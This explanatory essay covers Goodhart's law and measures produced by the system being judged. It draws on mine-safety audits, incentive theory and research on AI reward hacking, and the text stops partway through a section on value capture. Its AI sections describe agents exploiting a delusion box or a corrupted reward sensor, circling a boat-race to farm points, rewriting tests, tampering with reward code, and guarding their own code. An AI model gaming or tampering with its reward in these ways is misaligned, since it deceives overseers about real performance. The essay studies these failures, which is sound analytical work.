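# Goodhart's law and self-reference: how systems come to be judged by signals they produce themselves

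## What it means for a system to be judged by its own signals

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and later writers have applied it to schools, hospitals, policing, scientific publishing and machine learning. The measure is self-referential when the system being judged also produces it. For example, a regulator counts its own inspections, a social media platform counts the posts it has removed, and a language model in training is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The score can then rise without any change in the harm or benefit it is meant to measure.

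### A completion rate near 100 percent

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, is responsible for preventing death, illness and injury in mines. A 1977 law requires it to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA reported that it had completed 100 percent of these inspections in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and 99.71 percent in 2021. The department's Office of Inspector General analysed 78,598 inspections from fiscal years 2018 to 2021 and estimated in *COVID-19* (2023) that MSHA had failed to complete 1,589 mandatory inspections.

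Most of the gap came from visits to idle mines. Inspectors are not allowed to announce visits, so they sometimes arrive on a day when the mine is not operating, or at a site that a portable mine has already left. MSHA let such a visit cancel the requirement to inspect, which accounted for 982 of the missing inspections. The auditors attributed an estimated 598 more to data entry. Inspectors chose the code for a full inspection when they opened the record, before the visit, and did not correct it when the inspection fell through. In the remaining nine cases, there was neither an inspection nor an idle visit. MSHA's leadership disputed the treatment of idle visits, which it regarded as replacements for actual inspections. The auditors replied that nobody inspects an entire mine on such a visit.

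The auditors could recompute the requirements for 7,802 mines, which together needed about 12,867 inspections a year. They found 991 missing over four years, so the true completion rate for those mines was near 98 percent, and MSHA had modestly overstated it. But they could not establish the full extent of the problem, and the count of required inspections was less reliable than the count of completed ones. The statute does not discuss exemptions based on a mine's operating status, but MSHA created seven statuses and requires no inspections at mines it lists as new, temporarily idle or abandoned. Not inspecting those mines therefore cannot lower its completion rate. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2025) later found working mines listed under statuses such as "new" and "abandoned". It also found that MSHA had made no mandatory inspections at mines in at least three Pacific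 territories where it knew miners were working.

Programme evaluation distinguishes between activities, outputs and outcomes. An activity is something staff do, such as driving to a mine. An output is a countable product of the work, such as a completed inspection or a fine. An outcome is the state of the outside world that the system exists to change, here the number of miners who die, fall ill or get hurt. Crediting an idle visit treats an activity as an output. Reading a high completion rate as proof of safe mines treats an output as an outcome, which would be a mistake even if every inspection had taken place.

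The same gap appears at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees most other American workplaces. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes weekly calls in which national officials reviewed each region's progress towards goals that included a number of inspections. OSHA had recently revised its measures for state-run safety programmes, but they still mostly measured outputs, such as the average number of violations per inspection. The agency acknowledged that it knew relatively little about how effective its own policies were. This weakened its case when it raised its penalties in 2010 and recommended that the states do likewise. Only two did, and the states' association objected that OSHA had no empirical studies showing that higher penalties deter violations.

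OSHA worried about relying too heavily on outcomes. The worry is partly justified, because injuries also vary with the economy and the mix of industries, and a falling injury rate does not by itself show that inspections caused the fall. But counting inspections does not solve that problem, because it leaves out injuries altogether.

A proxy is a measured quantity used in place of an outcome that is hard to observe. An internal signal is a proxy made from the system's own activity, records or judgements, such as MSHA's completion rate. An external anchor is a measurement of the outcome that the judged system neither produces nor controls. Whether a number is internal or external depends on who is being judged. Employers' injury reports come from outside OSHA, so they can help anchor a judgement of it, but they are an internal signal when OSHA uses them to judge the employers. The reports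 are also incomplete. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), employers filed no injury data for more than half of the workplaces that met the reporting criteria. Hospital or death records would be a better anchor for judging both OSHA and the employers.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's own claim was narrower than the law now named after him. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as writing that any regularity economists observe in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose that spending has risen and fallen with the stock of money for twenty years, and a central bank holds the money stock down to slow spending. Banks and borrowers then move to forms of credit that the official definition of money leaves out, and the old relation breaks even if nobody lies.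 Goodhart's contribution was to warn that a correlation from a period when nobody acted on it is weak evidence of what will happen when somebody does.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about how to evaluate social programmes, considered how people respond to measurement when they have something at stake. In the paper reprinted as Campbell (2011), he proposed "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His employment-office example shows the second effect. Staff rated by cases handled held quick and ineffective interviews, while staff rated by placements concentrated on the easiest applicants and neglected those who most needed help.

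Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had long depended on the vote counts, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. On this account, using a number to make decisions creates pressure to distort it, and safeguards may not be enough to prevent that. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

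The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to page 308 of a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, *'Improving ratings'* (online 2009). Strathern was adapting a sentence Keith Hoskin had written the year before, and her immediate subject was examinations. The more a good result is expected, the less well it distinguishes one student from another. Her version applies to any measure, not only monetary statistics. Goodhart wrote of a tendency and Campbell of a matter of degree, whereas Strathern's sentence, read on its own, suggests that making a measure a target spoils it outright. Campbell's version is the easiest to test, because it predicts more distortion where more depends on the number.

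The evidence suggests that Campbell reached the idea about a year before Goodhart. *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently*, a note on a personal website, dates Campbell's conference talks to May and October 1974, with precursors from around 1969, and Goodhart's papers to a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975. The note also reports that Jeff Rodamar investigated the question in 2018 and concluded that Campbell came first. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the same order and treats the two discoveries as independent. Manheim and Garrabrant had earlier written only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence.

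### What self-reference adds

An ordinary proxy measures something outside the system. Campbell describes an experimental school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which made the scores useless as a measure of learning. Even so, they could raise the scores only through the pupils' answers, and anyone who doubted the results could have given the same pupils a different test.

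A police clearance rate is the share of crimes that a department solves. The police themselves receive the complaints, decide which to record, and declare cases solved, so they can raise the rate by leaving complaints unrecorded or by recording them only after solving them. Campbell observed that such evasions are hard to check "since there is no independent record of the complaints". He also cited the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Each confession raised the clearance rate, but Skolnick believed that many were false.

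Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as G(s) and the metric as M(s), where s is the state of the system under study. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relation between goal and metric under optimisation. We can divide s into w, the world outside the judged system, and r, the judged system's own acts and records. The outcome is G(w). An ordinary proxy is M(w), which measures some part of the outside world, perhaps poorly. An internal signal is M(r), which carries information about w only if the records match what the system did and those acts affect the outcome. The system controls the records, and often nobody has measured how its acts affect the outcome.

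Someone who doubts an ordinary proxy can take a second reading of the same thing, but the only evidence for checking an internal signal often comes from the system that produced it. For example, OSHA gave Nevada's state-run safety programme favourable annual reviews, which generally did not include an on-site examination of the state's inspection files. According to GAO, OSHA carried out a special review only after a dozen workers had died on Las Vegas construction sites within 18 months between 2006 and 2008. That review found significant problems in how the state enforced its rules.

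Internal signals still have uses. A manager needs to know how many inspections the staff completed, and GAO itself called such tracking useful. Problems arise when people have to rely on the count as evidence about injuries.

### Four roles in one's own evaluation

Saying that a system "produces" its signal is imprecise, because producing a signal takes four separate jobs: generating the events to be counted, recording them, judging whether each one qualifies, and setting the rule that turns the count into success or failure. A system may do all of these jobs or only some.

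| Signal | Produces the events | Records them | Judges them | Sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections (MSHA) | Yes: its inspectors make the visits | Yes: inspectors enter the codes | Yes: its supervisors certify inspections | In part: the statute fixes the frequency, MSHA decides which mines count |
| Audit reports (an OSHA regional office auditing itself) | Yes: its staff do the work and the audit | Yes | Yes | In part: the region picks the topics of some audits |
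| Removed posts (a platform) | Yes: it takes the posts down | Yes | Yes: its reviewers and software apply the rules | Usually: it writes the rules and chooses the target |
| A model's majority answer | Yes: the model generates the answers | No: training software tallies them | Yes: its commonest answer stands in for the correct one | No: developers choose the reward rule |

MSHA's inspection figures were wrong in several ways. Its inspectors made idle visits in place of inspections and entered wrong codes in the records. The agency calculated its completion rate from data that included inspections no supervisor had certified, against its own guidance. It also gave some working mines statuses that exempted them from the inspection requirement. The audit *COVID 19 MSHA Did Not Complete or Accurately Report Mandatory Inspections* recommended, among other things, that the agency define how to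 calculate the rate each year. These faults need different repairs. An independent record of visits would have exposed the wrong codes, but a working mine that MSHA had classed as abandoned would still have been exempt from inspection.

OSHA's regional officials generally assigned their own staff to audit their own offices. A 2010 directive required the national office to take part in the comprehensive audits, but GAO found no sign that it had joined any of them. Government auditing standards require auditors to be independent, both in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable outsider. GAO objected that OSHA had no way to ensure the regional audits were impartial, though it did not show that they had reached wrong conclusions.

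The number of roles a system fills is a poor guide to the risk. A model that learns from its own majority answer fills only two roles, but one is judge, so it will treat a wrong answer as correct if it gives that answer often enough.

### An unofficial name, and why fraud is not necessary

"Goodhart-style self-reference" is a convenient label for this arrangement, not a standard term in any field. It combines Goodhart's and Campbell's laws with the distinction evaluators draw between outputs and outcomes and the rule that auditors be independent. It is unrelated to the self-referential sentences that logicians study. The nearest category in Manheim and Garrabrant is "metric manipulation", in which a regulator sets the metric directly and changes nothing else, as when a teacher alters grades. Self-reference makes such manipulation easy, but a system that keeps its own score may still keep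 it accurately.

A misleading score does not imply a dishonest scorekeeper. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General traced MSHA's errors to weak internal controls, which the agency had not effectively improved since a 2011 audit found similar faults. Failing to correct a code can be carelessness. The agency's leaders defended to the auditors their policy of counting visits to idle mines as replacements for inspections, although they had not published how many inspections it eliminated. Staff may also come to treat the measure as the goal itself (surrogation), or faithfully carry out a policy that does little for the goal (means-ends decoupling). Chance alone can also make scores misleading, because if a metric equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest scores partly selects for lucky noise. An investigator who looked only for false entries at MSHA would have found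 some wrong codes but missed every working mine that the agency had excused from inspection through the statuses it assigned.

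## Why the signal can rise while the outcome does not

The school contractors in Texarkana could have raised the signal, their pupils' test scores, by teaching well. Scores would then have risen because the outcome, what the pupils knew, had improved. Teaching the answers to the test was a direct route, a way to raise the signal without changing the outcome.

A system that produces the signal it is judged by can usually raise that signal from the start without improving the outcome. With an ordinary proxy, somebody first has to find a way to do this, and using it may be risky or expensive. An agency's inspection count, for example, goes up by one when an inspector records an inspection, whether or not it made anybody safer. The count and the injury rate are related only because both depend on what inspectors do. If inspectors change what they do, the count can rise without injuries falling.

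### One inspector with forty hours

Suppose an inspector has 40 hours a week. A thorough inspection takes four hours and finds a hazard half the time. A cursory one takes one hour and finds a hazard 5 percent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that employers fix every hazard found and inspectors never invent any, so the number of hazards found can stand for the outcome.

| The week's work | Inspections counted | Hazards found, on average |
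|---|---|---|
| 20 hours, all thorough | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 hours, all thorough | 10 | 5 |
| 40 hours, half thorough and half cursory | 25 | 3.5 |
| 40 hours, all cursory | 40 | 2 |

As long as all inspectors work thoroughly and differ only in their hours, the number of inspections is an excellent proxy for the number of hazards found. Someone who works twice as long completes twice as many inspections and finds twice as many hazards. An agency that studied its old records would see one hazard for every two inspections, and might expect an inspector with a target of 40 inspections to find 20 hazards. But 40 thorough inspections would take 160 hours, so the inspector can meet the target only by making every inspection cursory, and finds two hazards as a result.

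When hours are fixed but the method can vary, each hour moved from thorough to cursory work adds 0.75 inspections and lowers the expected number of hazards found by 0.075. Up to ten inspections, each additional inspection raises the expected number of hazards found by 0.5. From ten to forty, each additional inspection lowers it by 0.1. The count is still accurate at forty, since all 40 visits took place.

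*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI training failures, describes the underlying problem as compression. An evaluator gives the same score to different kinds of behaviour, and strong pressure to raise the score favours whichever kind takes the least effort. Here the two kinds of inspection take four hours and one hour, but both score one point.

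The reversal depends on the figures. If cursory inspections found a hazard more than 12.5 percent of the time, forty of them would find more than five hazards, and the higher inspection count would go with a better outcome. So an agency cannot tell whether its count is misleading unless it knows how often cursory inspections find hazards.

### Rewarding one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied the general problem of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears the personal cost of that effort, C. The employer receives a benefit, B, but sees only a noisy signal, x, of the measured tasks. The wage is αx + β, where α is the rate of pay for measured performance and β is a fixed amount.

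The worker adds effort to a task until the pay for a little more effort equals the personal cost of supplying it. If all the tasks draw on the same pool of attention, that cost is the same for each, so the worker will divide effort between two tasks only if both pay equally at the margin. An unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so any positive pay rate α on the measured task draws all the effort into it.

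A fixed wage avoids this, provided that people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker does not mind working up to a certain amount of effort and, within that limit, will divide the time as instructed. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this form is a fixed wage. They use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, so a reward for speed is less likely to lower the quality of the work.

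For the inspector, making visits is the measured task and taking care is the unmeasured one. An inspector who is paid a salary and told to be thorough finds five hazards a week. With a bonus for each inspection, the inspector finds only two in the same 40 hours. The bonus might also encourage longer hours, but finding five hazards would take 100 hours of cursory work. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because careless inspections still find some hazards, but the bonus does harm for the same reason.

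The harm depends on how the tasks interact. In a more general version of the model, where task 1 is measured and task 2 is not, the numerator of the formula for the best rate of pay is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on task 2 becomes harder. The best rate falls, sometimes below zero, when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and rises when effort on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). For example, paying inspectors for visits would do less harm if visiting more sites taught them where to look for hazards.

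Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider workers who can manipulate the measure. The employer should then weaken the incentive until the real work it encourages balances the effort wasted on manipulation. The employer could also redesign the jobs. For example, an agency could pay some staff by volume to check paperwork quickly and pay others a salary to do thorough inspections, so that the bonus doesn't draw staff away from careful work.

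Their evidence is indirect. Studies of electronics firms had found that how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. The model predicts this pattern, along with weaker incentives for employed staff. This evidence shows that firms choose contracts as the theory suggests, but not how much unmeasured work suffers when an employer chooses the wrong one.

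### Four ways the relation breaks

The multitask model is about a worker who responds to pay, but proxies can also fail when nobody is responding to incentives. Manheim and Garrabrant sort proxy failures into four kinds by mechanism, and the inspector example can illustrate each one.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose every inspector works thoroughly, but some have sites close together and so complete more inspections. An agency that promotes the inspectors with the highest counts is partly selecting for short drives. If ability and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an inspector whose count is four above average is, on average, only two above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is mild, because the agency still ends up with better inspectors than it would by choosing at random.

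In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the outcome no longer holds. In the inspector's case, the relation changes at ten inspections, because nobody can do more than ten thorough ones in 40 hours. Records from people who never exceeded ten would not show the change. In a milder version, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the agency has fitted too simple a formula to it, such as a straight line to a gentle curve. The error is small within the old range and grows outside it.

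An agency can also break the relation between the signal and the outcome by its own intervention, which is called causal Goodhart. Suppose it notices that inspection counts and hazards found both rise with hours worked, and puts everybody on a 40-hour week. The agency may well find more hazards, but inspectors now differ mainly in method, so a high count suggests haste. Or it could start to count each building on a site as a separate inspection, which raises the total without finding any more hazards. This kind of failure can happen even when the theory is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who relies on an accurate model of wind speeds and puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind.

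Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different aims. For example, an inspector who receives a bonus for each inspection may start making cursory visits. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Adversarial Goodhart can also occur without a bonus. An inspector who wants a promotion and knows that supervisors rank staff by number of inspections can fill the year with small sites close to home.

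Self-reference makes the causal and adversarial kinds of Goodhart's law harder to tell apart. Manheim and Garrabrant class a teacher's altering of grades as causal if the teacher also uses the grades to make decisions, and as adversarial if someone else does. An agency that counts its own inspections fits both cases, because it manages its staff by the count and also reports it to a legislature. If the agency changes what it counts as an inspection, the new count can mislead both its managers and the legislature.

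### When more optimisation becomes useless or harmful

The inspector's count becomes a bad guide at a known point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the general case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They model optimisation as choosing the candidates with the highest M, and ask what happens to G as the choice becomes more selective. The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how often very large errors occur. Such errors are vanishingly rare under a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but much less rare under a power law, which has a thick one.

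| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, though its correlation with the measure among those selected slowly fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal improves, then stays level: more selection is useless |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its original average: more selection is harmful |
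| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The measure becomes an excellent guide |

If the pass mark is m, a candidate whose true value is g needs an error of at least m − g to pass. With exponential errors, those who pass exceed this minimum by the same amount on average, whatever it is, so their scores contain no further information about their quality. With power-law errors, the average excess grows in proportion to the minimum, so weaker candidates who pass tend to overshoot by more. Passing candidates with true value g have an average score of m + (m − g)/(β − 2), where a higher β means a thinner tail. This average falls as g rises, so among those who pass, a higher score is a sign of lower quality. At a very high pass mark, almost everyone who passes does so because of a very large error. Good and bad candidates are about equally likely to have one, so the average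 quality returns to what it would be without selection.

"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. In these cases with independent errors, extreme selection loses the gains but does not reduce the goal below its starting value.

Even a high correlation between measure and goal gives limited protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors are thick-tailed, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal. This threshold is nearly half of all candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for 0.99. Choosing the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds are rough guides, and they are much lower when the goal has a thick tail too.

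El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm. The measure underestimated how far past recommendations would shift a user's tastes, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8. The version with the highest measured score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. They treat the simulation as suggestive only.

The same distinction matters in AI training. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and add a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty may not help if the reward's errors have a thick tail. A model could behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer whose reward is far too high. Its average reward could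 then grow without limit while the penalty stayed close to zero and the answers were no more useful than before. If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of usefulness, further optimisation can keep making the answers more useful. The two open reward models tested in the paper looked mostly thin-tailed, so the theorem's warning applies more to other reward signals than to those two.

The inspector's count does harm even without a thick tail of unusually large errors, because cursory inspections use up hours that thorough ones need. The error therefore rises exactly when the outcome falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such dependence between error and goal. They find that when both are normally distributed, optimisation still improves the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the error. The inspector example fails this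 condition because, with hours fixed, a change of method changes the count much more than it changes the number of hazards.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner, the opposite of what the simple rule suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the expected goal can fall without limit if the worst candidates have the thickest-tailed errors. The thickness of the tail is therefore a reliable guide only when the error is independent of the goal. Internal signals often fail to meet that condition, because raising the signal takes time away from improving the outcome.

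Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point for a general-purpose AI in advance, because developers cannot write down the true goal in full and so cannot know the distribution of the proxy's error. This argument is strong. They also claim that harmful over-optimisation is the plausible default, but they infer this from how many things a proxy leaves out, and no measurement yet supports it. The danger also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently constrained agent can benefit from a proxy that would lead a more capable one to disaster.

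### A system that can write its own reward

In the limiting case, changing the signal directly takes no effort, as if the inspector could type any number into the agency's records from home. Ring and Orseau studied this case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using a "delusion box" that sits between an idealised agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an action and a program for the box. The program receives what the world would have shown the agent and can replace it with anything the agent likes. The initial program passes everything on unchanged.

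Suppose an agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of what it observes, and it may have a box that it can program to show a constant reward of 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to having the box, and r the average reward it expects if it has the box and leaves it alone. Programming the box has an expected reward above P. Leaving it alone has an expected reward below P × r + (1 − P), even if a world without the box always gives the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If ordinary activity yields 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

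Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for two other agents. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to fake them, and an agent that scores points for correct predictions uses it to feed itself an easily predicted sequence. But an agent whose utility comes from ruling out false theories about its environment gains little from the box, because output it programmed itself teaches it nothing about the outside world.

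Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code as well. Under simplified conditions, the best strategy for the reward-maximiser became the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. Because the reward-maximiser already had complete control of its score, its only reason to attend to the outside world was to avoid losing that control. These are informal arguments about what an objective favours when an agent has unlimited computing power. A weaker system may never find a way to control its score.

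Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, generalised the problem to any gap between true and observed reward, including accidental ones. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Another example is a real program, trained on a boat-racing game, that went in circles hitting the same targets and earned a high score while losing every race.

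"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if there are no limits on how the observed reward can be corrupted, no agent can do well in every case. Each possible world has a mirror world with identical observations but with good and bad states swapped. An agent will act the same way in both, so what it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case shortfall against an agent that knows the true reward is therefore at least half the largest shortfall possible. Even when only a few states are corrupt, an agent that cautiously treats the observed reward as mere evidence of the true reward can fail almost completely.

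The agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so whatever distorts the reward in the shower also distorts the agent's only evidence about the shower. An agency has the same problem when its only record of a visit comes from the inspector who made the visit.

Everitt and colleagues considered agents that can learn about one state from another. If at most q states give false readings, the agent can learn the true rewards as long as it can observe each state either from one known to give true readings or from more than 2q others, since a majority of those readings must be correct. For an agency with at most one unreliable inspector, this means sending three inspectors to each site, or one it knows to be reliable. The guarantee depends on the limit q being correct. If all three inspectors have learned to overlook the same hazard, three are unreliable instead of one, and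 the majority is wrong.

A later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects to show when an agent could have a reason to tamper. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's action to the reward. Removing every such path removes the incentive, however capable the agent is, but the presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

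Everitt and colleagues distinguish two targets for tampering. In their running example, an agent earns a point for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent could rewrite the program that calculates the reward so that rocks score as diamonds, or it could make a rock look like a diamond to the sensor. They thought the agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. By 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewritten tests and exploited logs among the typical patterns in AI agents that write code and use tools.

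An agent gains from faking its sensor only if its reward depends on observations. Its utility can instead be defined over the state of the world, as estimated by its own model. Painting a rock then gains the agent nothing, because an accurate model still represents it as a painted rock. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach and accepts that it requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The estimate is still the agent's own judgement, however, so an outsider who uses it to judge the agent's performance is again relying on an internal signal.

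### When an internal signal stays sound

An internal signal can still be a good guide if the counted act reliably produces the outcome and the system cannot easily change how it performs the act. If every inspection had to follow a four-hour procedure, the inspector's count would again be twice the number of hazards. The relation also has to hold over the whole range that the target covers. Old records would support a target of ten inspections, but they would not show whether the relation holds at forty.

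Where an easier method does exist, the signal can stay reliable if people lose more than they gain by using it. Thorough work earns the inspector a quarter of a point per hour, and cursory work earns a full point. Suppose a second inspector rechecks one inspection in ten and always recognises cursory work. The agency would have to deduct at least 7.5 points for each cursory inspection it catches to remove the advantage. If it only cancels the point, it has to recheck three inspections in four. Such checks work because the inspector being judged does not control them, which makes them an external anchor.

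The reward also has to leave people room for work that nobody measures. Counting visits is safer when careful work and frequent visits support each other, and safer still when little depends on the count. Abolishing the bonus does not remove all the pressure to raise the count, because people can adopt a measure as their own goal without being paid to.

None of these conditions is visible in the signal. A week with ten recorded inspections could contain ten thorough visits or ten cursory ones followed by 30 idle hours, and someone would have to look at the sites to know which.

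## How a measure replaces the goal in people and organisations

An inspector who rushes visits to earn a bonus still knows that making a visit is not the same as finding a hazard. The multitask model assumes this, but some people stop noticing the difference. They keep raising the count even when nobody pays them to, and they sincerely report that the work is going well. An organisation can also treat the count as the goal, even if none of its members confuses the two.

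### Surrogation

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term surrogation for treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates thinks of the score as satisfaction itself. If the score rises because the firm has stopped surveying customers who complain, that manager believes satisfaction has improved.

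Choi and colleagues drew on attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager who is asked whether customers are satisfied recalls the latest score. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found more surrogation when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic objective than when it depended on several. A plausible reason is that several measures sometimes disagree. A manager who sees satisfaction scores rise while repeat purchases fall has to ask what both numbers are meant to represent.

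In a later study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), the same researchers found that people who had chosen the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, they found no such benefit from deliberating about the strategy without choosing it. A firm that consults its managers and then imposes a strategy may therefore gain little protection. The result concerns choosing a strategy, so it does not show that staff would surrogate less if they wrote their own targets.

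Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine kept microorganisms within the accepted range but could still harm water quality, and the options that saved more money lowered it further. The instructions warned that poorer water might seriously affect people who were very old, very young or ill. Half the participants received a fixed sum worth $5 on top of a small fee, and the other half received 20 percent of the plant's savings in an experimental currency.

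The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. The gap is about one standard deviation, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid about savings and the other half that it was flexible and would consider warnings. Participants noticed the difference when asked later, but it hardly affected their choices, which averaged 6.03 and 5.58. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. With only 40 people in each group, though, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

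The bonus changed what participants did, but it may not have changed what they thought, because someone who fully understood the risk to the water still earned more by choosing a higher option. To separate confusion from self-interest, researchers have to remove the financial incentive. *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, did so and found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay did not depend on it. It also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the objective apart.

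Brain scans fit this explanation. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation, but this correlation does not prove that making managers think for longer would reduce it. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested a more practical remedy, a more flexible measurement system, in an experiment on product innovation. It partly succeeded, reducing surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and investing in one project meant giving up another.

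How to repair a failing measure depends on whether people are chasing a bonus or have come to treat the measure as the goal itself, which is surrogation. If mine inspectors rush visits only for the money, abolishing the bonus should solve most of the problem, and the inspectors could explain what had gone wrong. If they have come to equate visits with safety, abolishing the bonus may change little, and when asked whether mines are getting safer, they will answer based on the number of inspections.

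### Value capture

Surrogation is a mistake about what a number represents, whereas *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), is about a change in what people care about. It describes a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera with their friend because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

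Nguyen's definition of value capture has three conditions. First, a person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. Second, their surroundings offer an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified and often numerical. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Nguyen does not count it as capture if someone uses a step counter for a few months, asks whether it has made them feel healthier, and abandons it if it has not, since that person keeps the proxy under control.

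He also describes a less visible form, application capture, in which people describe their values as before but apply them through the metric. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding while judging each of her papers by its citations, so nobody could detect the change by asking her what she values. Similarly, an agency can keep promising safe workplaces in its mission statement after its managers have begun to judge every decision by the number of inspections.

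Nguyen's argument that capture does harm has five steps:

1. People and groups do better when their values fit their own circumstances. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder grades of rock, and happy once he looked for elegant climbs instead.
2. Finding values that fit takes trial and revision. Here he follows the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out a goal, notice whether it leaves them engaged or bored, and adjust it. Groups can do something similar. Improvising comedians learned by experience to accept and build on every suggestion, a rule that would not suit a philosophy seminar.
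3. Large institutions need metrics that mean the same thing everywhere, so that officials with little shared background can record, add and compare them. Such metrics have to leave out whatever only local people understand.
4. The people who live with these metrics cannot adjust them. If every law school could change the ranking formula to suit its own mission, the ranking would no longer compare schools.
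5. People who adopt such a metric as their own value therefore get one designed for an institution's needs, and they give up the revision that could have improved it.

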